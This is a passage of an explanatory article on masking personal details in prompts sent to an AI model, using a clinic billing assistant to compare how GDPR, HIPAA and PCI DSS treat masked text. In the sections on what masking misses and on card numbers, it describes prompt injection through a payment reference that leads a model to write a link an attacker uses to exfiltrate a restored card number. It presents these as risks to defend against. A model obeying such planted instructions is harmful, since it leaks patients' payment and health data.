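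For Dana's question, a billing tool that returns only the monthly charges is simpler than masking, because no detector has to find details that never enter the text. Masking is most useful for the free text that remains, such as a doctor's remark beside a charge.

### What goes around the mask?

Masking protects only the text it is applied to. Suppose the clinic masks what Dana types but not what the billing tool returns. Her question reaches the provider as "Why is PERSON_1's bill higher?", followed by a billing record containing Byrne's full name. The detector also has to run on tool results, retrieved documents and saved conversations every time the application calls the model.

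Files and images are harder to mask than plain text. A scanned referral letter is a picture, so a text detector finds nothing in it unless another program first extracts the words, and that program also makes mistakes. A document's file name or hidden properties may also contain the patient's name. One unmasked copy can undo the masking elsewhere, because a reader who sees an attachment that names Byrne and lists the same charges can tell that PERSON_1 is Byrne.

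Some data never goes through the clinic's application. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that other companies' tracking scripts in the web pages of AI chat services can pick up the context of a conversation and pass it on. If Dana uses such a page, a filter on the clinic's server has no effect on those scripts.

Masking doesn't stop prompt injection. An instruction planted in a payment reference contains no personal details, so the detector doesn't mask it and the model may follow it. Masking does reduce what an attacker can learn from the context, because a placeholder reveals little without the clinic's table linking it to the original details.

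The restoring step can cancel that benefit. Suppose planted text makes the model write a link that ends in CARD_1 and leads to an attacker's website. The restoring program replaces the placeholder with Byrne's real card number. If the chat window then loads the link automatically, the number goes to the attacker, even though the model never had it. The clinic should therefore restore details only in the plain text that Dana sees, after removing links and images, or in a message or web request to an outsider after ordinary code has checked the recipient.

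De Bourcy and colleagues describe Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee". They recommend using it as one of several layers, with human review for medical and financial text. Nobody at the clinic has time to review every question, but someone could at least check which free text the billing tool sends, and check again whenever that changes.

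## Does masking before inference satisfy the law?

Masking text before sending it to a model usually helps an organisation meet the rules. Whether it also takes the text outside the rules, so that a clinic sending masked bills would need no special contract with the model provider, depends on which rules apply. The GDPR and HIPAA can differ on whether they cover the same masked message.

The masked note on Byrne's bill refers to her as PERSON_1 and her card as CARD_1, but it still includes her job as a ferry captain, her Wilson's disease, a video consultation on 12 March and an extra blood test. The clinic keeps the table that links the placeholders to the real details. The note is at best pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately. Her job, illness and consultation date may identify her even without the table.

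### Personal data for one party but not another

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a similar arrangement in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*SRB*). The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. They first had to prove their identity. The agency stored that proof separately, gave each comment a random code, and sent 1,104 comments to the audit firm Deloitte. Only the agency could match the codes to names.

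Some commenters complained that the agency's privacy statement didn't mention Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, upheld the complaints. It argued before the court that pseudonymised data is always personal data, because somebody has the information needed to identify people.

The CJEU rejected that argument. The comments were still personal data for the agency, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte. That would be the case only if Deloitte could neither undo the agency's safeguards nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other data. It is enough for the risk of identification to be insignificant in practice, for instance because identifying someone is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

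The agency still lost on the duty to inform people. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the agency. It therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The clinic likewise has to tell Byrne which model provider, or at least what kind of company, will receive her data, even if the provider only gets masked text.

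The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which the CJEU reads in the same way as the GDPR. According to its press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the CJEU has sent the case back to the lower court.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (consultation draft, July 2026) set out how to test whether data is anonymous. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising company that receives only pseudonyms from several websites and uses them to decide which adverts each visitor sees. If the clinic replaced Byrne's name with PERSON_1 in every conversation for a year, and the provider built a profile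 under that label, the provider would have identified her in this sense.

The draft has three criteria. In "No Inference", the word means deducing facts about a person, not running a model.

| Criterion | When data meets it | Byrne's masked note |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | It contains no combination of details that is unique to one person | Fails, because few if any other ferry captains have Wilson's disease and had a consultation on 12 March |
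| No Linkage | Nobody can match it to other data about the same person | Probably fails, because her employer's leave calendar may show the same day |
| No Inference | Nobody can use it to deduce something about a particular person that could affect them and that isn't just general knowledge | Fails for a colleague who recognises her and so learns her diagnosis |

Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to examine it further. The criteria suit large datasets better than single prompts, because a message about one patient contains only one record, which is necessarily unique within that message. For a prompt, it is more useful to ask whether the record would stand out among all the people it might describe.

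General facts don't become personal data when someone applies them to a person. If a medical website states that people with Wilson's disease need regular blood tests, a reader who knows that Byrne has the disease can deduce that she needs them, but the website contains no data about her.

An organisation can assess anonymity separately for each party that might get the data, based on whether that party could realistically identify someone. It can also ask whether anybody at all could. The second test is simpler and safer, but the organisation may end up treating data as personal when it is anonymous to everyone who will actually receive it.

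One identifiable patient can make a whole collection of prompts count as personal data. If the clinic kept 10,000 masked prompts together and only the ferry captain was identifiable, the EDPB would treat all of them as personal data unless the clinic handled her prompt separately.

### A provider that works for the clinic

For the billing assistant, paragraph 15 of the draft matters more than the three criteria. Under that paragraph, a company that processes information on another party's behalf has to judge from that party's perspective whether the information is personal. The clinic can restore Byrne's name, so the masked note is personal data for the clinic, as the comments were for the agency in *SRB*. The provider answers Dana's question on the clinic's behalf, so the note is personal data for the provider too, even if nobody there could find out who PERSON_1 is.

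Deleting the table after each answer wouldn't change this, because the clinic still has the original bill and could match the note to it by the date and the blood test. Better masking wouldn't change it either. A stranger couldn't identify the patient from "PERSON_1's later bill includes one more blood test than the earlier one," but the clinic's own log shows whose bill Dana had open.

The provider therefore still has a processor's duties, including those on contracts, security, transfers outside the EU and reporting breaches to the clinic. Masking also needs a legal basis and an exception to the ban on using health data, because the software reads the unmasked bill. The EDPB presumes that the basis and exception for the billing work also cover the masking, provided the masking is part of that work.

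The EDPB also warns organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. An American clinic could easily make this mistake, because text that meets HIPAA's definition of "de-identified" may still be personal data in Ireland. A privacy notice that used the word could mislead Byrne.

### A provider with its own purposes

If the provider keeps the masked prompts to improve its own models, it decides why and how to use them, so the EDPB would assess the prompts from the provider's perspective. The draft's example is a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the provider had no realistic way to identify the patients, the prompts would be anonymous for it, and the GDPR wouldn't restrict how it used them.

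The provider would find that hard to show if it shares prompts with anyone. Under paragraph 21, if the provider is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying the patients, the data is personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the provider. Model providers use subcontractors, and a US court has made OpenAI hand over millions of users' chats. A recipient that already had other medical records might recognise Byrne from the date and the disease.

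The EDPB took the phrase "cannot be ruled out" from *SRB*. Read literally, it would make almost any detailed health text personal data as soon as someone shared it. It covers less when read with the requirement that both the transfer and the means of identification be reasonably likely.

A contract term that forbids the provider from identifying patients would help only a little. Under paragraph 34, a contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it, so it can support technical measures but not replace them. A ban in law counts for more, since people generally obey the law, but the EDPB would disregard even that if there were evidence of a concrete risk that someone would break it. The EDPB lists criminals, rogue employees and a person's own colleagues among those whose abilities may matter. Since thieves copied prompts from at least three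 model hosts in 2026, a provider can't assume that only law-abiding people will read them.

The provider also couldn't rely on having no motive to identify the patients. The EDPB cautions against treating this as a safeguard, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

In paragraphs 92 and 93, the EDPB says that most known identification techniques already run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. It expects AI agents to make them even cheaper and to speed up the gathering of public information. Researchers have used an agent to identify forum users for a few dollars each. AI helps less when the missing information is private, such as Byrne's diagnosis.

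Even if the prompts were anonymous for the provider, the text would still be personal health data when it left the clinic, and the exception that covers billing doesn't cover improving another company's product. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) argues that when re-identification is only theoretical, disclosure should be easier to justify because the data isn't personal for the recipient, particularly when an organisation relies on its legitimate interests. That argument may work for ordinary customer records, but legitimate interests don't lift the separate ban on using health data.

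### Is the EDPB right about processors?

A model provider could challenge paragraph 15, because the CJEU did not hold in *SRB* that a processor must take its controller's perspective. The provider could point out that Deloitte was also working under a contract. The EDPS raised this in court, and the judges still accepted that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. They also reasoned that a company that can't identify someone can't have legal duties that depend on identifying them. The law firm Skadden, in *EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not Personal Data* (2025), welcomed the judgment's emphasis on the recipient's perspective and the real likelihood of re-identification, and expects the judgment to open up new uses of data.

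The EDPB defends its rule on the ground that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing their work. The rule can also be reconciled with *SRB*, because the facts differ. The agency had engaged Deloitte as an "independent valuer", and the judges referred to processing under Deloitte's own control, whereas a provider answering Dana's question follows the clinic's instructions. The argument about impossible duties is weak here, because a processor can protect a text, follow instructions and report a theft without knowing whom the text describes.

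The reporting duty is a good reason to prefer the EDPB's reading. If masked prompts weren't personal data for the provider, the GDPR wouldn't require it to tell the clinic that thieves had copied them. The clinic might then never learn that the thieves had the ferry captain's diagnosis. A contract could require the same notice, but only if the clinic had asked for it.

The EDPB's rule gives providers less reason to encourage masking, because a provider that receives only masked text has the same legal status as one that receives names.

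None of this guidance is final. In January 2025 the EDPB published separate draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, which treat data as personal if the controller or someone else can link it back to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). The CJEU took a narrower view eight months later, so the final version will probably have to change. The EDPB was still working on that version in early 2026, according to the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. It does not appear to have finalised either set of guidelines since.

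### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may also change the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have stated in the definition of personal data that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

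The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 EU countries, defended both ideas as important simplifications when governments moved to drop them. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both ideas in a joint opinion, arguing that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", and that the Commission shouldn't decide how far data protection law extends. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

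The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The EDPB would give technical and legal advice on pseudonymisation, as Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In an earlier note, the Council described this advice as an opinion that would specify how to determine whether pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people.

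Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected in June that the Council had given up too much, because its draft at the time moved the test of each organisation's own abilities out of the binding text and into a recital, which only guides interpretation. Under the recital, "the controller or the processor" would assess identifiability in light of its actual capabilities. If the final law kept those words, a model provider could use them against paragraph 15 by arguing that only its own abilities count, not the clinic's.

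The European Parliament had no position on the Digital Omnibus as of 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Rudl reports that it should have one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't start before then. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online tracking in *Ranking* (2026), so the text could still change a great deal.

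The clinic can identify Byrne, so the masked note would remain personal data for it under both the Commission's and the Council's wording of the definition. The change in definition could affect the provider, especially one that uses prompts for its own purposes. Such a provider might gain more from another clause on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this clause would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Rudl describes it more cautiously, as permission based on a company's legitimate interests, with a right to object. A separate provision with added safeguards would cover sensitive data such as diagnoses.

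### What masking achieves while the GDPR applies

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR name pseudonymisation as an example of a suitable measure. The EDPB's 2025 draft explains how pseudonymisation can support the principles in Article 5, according to VPH Institute's *The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopts pseudonymisation guidelines*. Masking is therefore good evidence that the clinic designed the assistant with privacy in mind.

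Masking can also affect whether a clinic must report a theft of data. If thieves copied a prompt saying only that PERSON_1's later bill included an extra blood test, the clinic could reasonably conclude that Byrne was unlikely to be at risk. It would record the breach but wouldn't have to notify the Irish authority. The clinic would struggle to reach the same conclusion if the thieves copied the ferry captain's note.

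Masked data can still be more than the model needs. Even with every name replaced, Byrne's full chart would contain far more than a question about two bills requires. Masking also doesn't restrict which clerks may ask about which patients, and it doesn't log their questions.

### HIPAA lets the clinic keep the key

Under HIPAA, the clinic can keep the table and still send text that no longer counts as PHI. Section 164.514 of the rules contains two methods for de-identifying PHI.

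The first method, Safe Harbor, requires the clinic to remove 18 kinds of identifier, whether they concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of most zip codes
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
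- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

Byrne's masked note fails Safe Harbor because it contains "12 March". Shortening the date to "March" wouldn't help, since Safe Harbor allows only the year. Dana's question about why the March bill is higher than February's has the same problem, because it names two months. The application could replace them with "the later bill" and "the earlier bill".

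Her job is a harder case. Occupation isn't on the list, but HHS's 2012 guidance on de-identification warns that a distinctive one, such as university president, can reveal a patient's identity. "Ferry captain" alone describes many people, but combined with a rare disease it might count as a unique characteristic. A clinic that realised this would have actual knowledge that she could be identified.

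HHS also says that knowing about research on re-identification doesn't count as actual knowledge that a particular text can identify someone. The clinic could therefore read that AI agents can name people from a few clues and still rely on Safe Harbor. The EDPB would expect the same clinic to take those agents into account. Safe Harbor gives a clinic more certainty, but its list has barely changed since 2000, long before AI agents could re-identify people.

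Under the other method, Expert Determination, a specialist in statistical methods must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The specialist must also document the methods and results. HHS has not set a figure for "very small". An expert could allow the clinic to keep the month of a bill, or even a full date, if enough patients shared the remaining details.

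Section 164.514(c) allows the clinic to attach a code to de-identified text so that it can re-identify the patient later. The code may not be derived from information about the patient. The clinic may not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or disclose the means of re-identification. PERSON_1 qualifies if the clinic numbers people in the order they appear, but "AB" for Aoife Byrne doesn't, because it comes from her name. HHS also rejects codes made by hashing, or scrambling, an identifier without a secret key. A recipient could hash every possible patient number and look for a match.

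Under HIPAA, the result depends on what the shared text reveals, so the clinic could send "PERSON_1's later bill includes one more blood test than the earlier one" as de-identified data and keep the table. A provider that received only such text wouldn't be a business associate. In the EDPB's view, the same sentence is personal data for both companies, because the clinic can find out who PERSON_1 is.

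### Free text and restored names

Few clinics should rely on this result for free text. Safe Harbor makes no allowance for errors, and HHS applies it to free text as well as database fields. If the detector missed an identifier in 18% of notes, which is possible even with 98% recall, a clinic sending 500 notes a day would send about 90 that contain PHI. Without a business associate agreement, each would be a disclosure HIPAA doesn't permit.

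The clinic should therefore sign the agreement and treat masking as an extra safeguard. If masking missed a name, the name would then go to a company that HIPAA allows to receive it. Masking would also support the clinic's risk management and help it send only the minimum necessary information.

Expert Determination suits free text better because it allows a very small risk. The expert could test the detector on a sample of the clinic's notes and estimate how often it misses something that identifies a patient. That estimate would hold only for similar notes. If the clinic replaced the detector or opened the assistant to patients, whose messages differ from doctors' notes, it would need to ask the expert again.

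When the program replaces PERSON_1 with "Aoife Byrne" on Dana's screen, the answer becomes PHI again, and the rules on access, logging and permitted uses apply to it. The restoring program should run on the clinic's own server. If the clinic put the matching table in the model's context so that the model could write the real names, it would disclose PHI to the provider. A company that offers masking as an online service receives the unmasked text, so it is also a business associate.

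### What counts as hiding a card number?

PCI DSS covers less than privacy rules do, because without the card number (PAN), nothing else in the note counts as card data. The clinic could replace the card number, leave in Byrne's name and diagnosis, and satisfy the card standard while breaking privacy rules. The standard uses "masking" narrowly to mean hiding digits on display, which is one of four methods that people often confuse.

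| Method | What happens to the card number | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Masking on display | The screen hides some digits, but the system still holds them all | None for that system |
| Truncation | The system permanently removes some digits | A system that receives only the truncated number isn't handling a PAN |
| Tokenisation | A substitute value replaces the number, which stays in a separate store | Systems that hold only tokens can fall out of scope, but the store can't |
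| Encryption | The full number remains in unreadable form | None for anyone who can decrypt it. A company without the key may be out of scope |

Even with truncation or tokenisation, a system falls out of scope only if it also can't affect the security of card data elsewhere.

Truncation works only if enough digits are removed. For a 16-digit card, the main brands allow an organisation to keep at most the first eight digits and any other four. The four missing digits leave 10,000 possible numbers, and the check digit rules out all but 1,000. A thief who also had an unkeyed hash of the card number could hash all 1,000 and find the match almost instantly, so the standard requires safeguards against combining the truncated number with the hash. Sending the model only the last four digits leaves 100 billion possible numbers.

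CARD_1 works like a token, because the provider can't work out the card number from it. But the clinic's table contains the real number, so the table is in scope and the rules on stored card numbers apply to it.

The masking program should delete verification codes rather than save them. If Byrne types her code into the chat and the program saves it in the table as CODE_1, the clinic may still be storing it after the bank has responded, which the standard forbids.

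The restoring step can also bring the provider back into scope. An attacker who controls the model's output could make the program restore the real card number inside a link, so the provider affects the security of card data even though it never receives any. The clinic can avoid this by never restoring full card numbers, since Dana is allowed to see only the last four digits anyway.

### One message under three sets of rules

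The table shows how all three sets of rules apply to the masked note about the ferry captain, assuming that the provider acts on the clinic's instructions and the clinic keeps the matching table.

| Question | GDPR | HIPAA | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules still cover the note at the clinic? | Yes, because the clinic can restore the name | Yes, because the date remains and the job may identify her | No, but they cover the table that holds the card number |
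| Do they cover it at the provider? | Yes, because a processor takes the controller's perspective | Yes, and the provider is a business associate | No, unless the provider could affect the security of card data |
| What if the clinic also removes the date, the job and the disease? | It is still personal data for both | It can count as de-identified if no other identifier remains | Nothing changes |
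| Which duties does masking help with? | Minimisation, data protection by design, security | Minimum necessary, risk management | Limiting scope and storage |
| What happens when the program restores the details? | The answer is personal data, as the masked text was | The answer is PHI | The answer is card data only if it contains the full number |
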